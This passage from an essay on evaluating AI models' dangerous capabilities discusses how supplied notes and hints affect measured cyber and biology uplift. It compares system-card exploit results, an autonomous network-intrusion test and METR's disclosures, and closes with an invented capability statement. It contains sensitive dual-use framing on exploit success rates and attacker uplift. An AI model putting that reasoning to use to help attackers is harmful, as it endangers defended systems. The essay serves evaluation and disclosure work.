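People can draw opposite conclusions from the same large gain. Some will say that the model had a dangerous ability all along and that evaluators must count it, because the agent still had to read the code, choose among the patterns in the notes and write a working program. Attackers can get notes too, so a test without notes measures a situation that serious attackers will avoid. An evaluator who ignores the gain may clear a model that becomes dangerous as soon as someone posts a good guide.

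Others will say that the result shouldn't count as the model's capability, because whoever wrote the notes did the hard part. Knowing which mechanisms matter and what order to try them in may be most of what separates an expert from a novice. If writing the notes takes someone who could already carry out the attack, the model only saves that person some routine work.

The gain alone can't settle this, because it compares an agent with notes to an agent without them. For the risk, it also matters what the agent adds for a person who already has the notes. Suppose novices always fail when they have neither, and the other results are as follows:

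| | Novice alone | Novice with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 0% | 10% |
| With notes, if the agent does the hard part | 5% | 70% |
| With notes, if the notes do the hard part | 60% | 70% |

The notes raise the agent's pass rate by 60 points in both cases, but a novice who has the notes gains 65 points from using the agent in one case and only 10 in the other. Park and Gleason didn't test people who had the notes but no agent, so their experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

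Anthropic's exercises come closer because they involved people, and they contain evidence for both views. In one, small teams of biologists with PhDs, each joined by a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The model seems to have supplied much of the expertise that the generalists lacked. With only five teams, though, the exercise could easily have missed a real difference, and the generalists had far more training and support than a novice would.

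In another exercise, science and engineering fellows at Anthropic tried to design a biological or chemical threat. They found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers, so they were supplying some of the hard part themselves. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

The teams also judged how much they had depended on the model. Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise rated the task impossible without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results from Anthropic's card for the next model, where 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without that model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. These are opinions, and a control group working without the model would measure how much it helped.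 If the estimates are right, the model mostly saved time, which matters a great deal to someone with a deadline but much less to a patient attacker.

Evaluators can handle the dispute by asking how general the notes are. If one page of advice helps with every task in a field, any user can paste it into the prompt, so the evaluator should supply it and count the successes. If a hint applies to only one target, someone has to produce a new one for each target. The agent and the hint's author share credit for any success that depends on the hint, and an assessor should attribute that success only to actors who could produce the hint. Finding out whether the model already had the knowledge requires separate tests of recall, but assessors can often decide about risk without that answer.

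### What system cards and evaluators disclose

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports what the model received in each cybersecurity test, and the amount varies widely.

| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | An entry point into the program, with no clues about the target | Top score, taking control of the program, on 17 of about 830 targets |
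| ExploitBench | A flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it | Full exploits in 222 of 410 runs |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier Claude model had found | Full exploits in 245 of 250 runs |

In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98% of the time, but it started from known crashes, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such attacks. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can almost always break into browsers, and the card gives readers enough information to see that. In OSS-Fuzz, where it had no clues, the model caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials but took control of about 2% of targets. The two tests use different programs and scoring, so the gap between 2% and 98% doesn't measure how much the known crashes helped.

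Anthropic also ran ExploitBench both with a single attempt and with a harness that told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. With the reminder, the average number of steps towards a full exploit rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. The reminder contained no facts, so this small gain came from persistence. But the total of 222 full exploits combines both versions, so it doesn't show how often the reminder turned a partial attack into a complete one. The flaws in ExploitBench date from after 2023 and the model's training data runs to June 2026, so the model may also have seen public accounts of many of them.

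Incomplete reporting can matter even when an agent receives no notes. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers planted no way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

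The result is strong evidence of unaided ability, but the developer's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The head start is a form of supplied knowledge or access, so anyone quoting the 12 successes should mention it. By the Wilson formula, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76% on this network, and they don't measure how the model would do on other networks.

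METR is unusually clear about which claims its evidence supports. In its September summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says it is assessing whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It adds that the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) separates the information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, from its own tests during 10 business days of access. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concludes that the model is a substantial step forward on checkable tasks, and says it based this mainly on one AI research task and information from Anthropic. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

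OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations that inform its decisions about risk thresholds under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results mattered to those decisions. It would help more if developers also stated in every card what result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's biological assessment for omitting this.

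None of these practices replaces running the model with and without the supplied material and comparing the results. A developer that already gives its model a patch or a set of crashes could run some of the same tasks without them and report both results.

### A statement an assessor could defend

A defensible statement names the configuration, the help the agent received, the people who could get the same help, and the situations that the evaluators did not test. Here is an invented example for a model that exploits software flaws:

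> In November 2026, the evaluators ran Model M in Harness H on 100 flaws in open-source programs, all of which became public after the model's training cutoff. The agent had one run per flaw in each of three conditions, with 20 million tokens per run and no internet access. Given only the program and the goal, it exploited 12 flaws (95% interval 7–20%). With general notes, it exploited 41 (32–51%), a gain of 29 points (19–39). It exploited 33 flaws only with the notes and 4 only without them. Given each flaw's description, location and fix, it exploited 83 (75–89%). A graduate student in computer security wrote the notes in four days from public reports, without seeing the test flaws. The evaluators therefore expect that a person with no security training who obtained similar notes could use this agent to exploit roughly two in five comparable flaws. The student's notes may not be the best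 available, so 41% is not an upper limit. The results do not show how much of the gain came from facts the model lacked. The evaluators did not test the agent with an expert guiding it, with the developer's safeguards on, or against systems that someone was defending. They will repeat the test within six months, or sooner if someone publishes better notes or a better harness.
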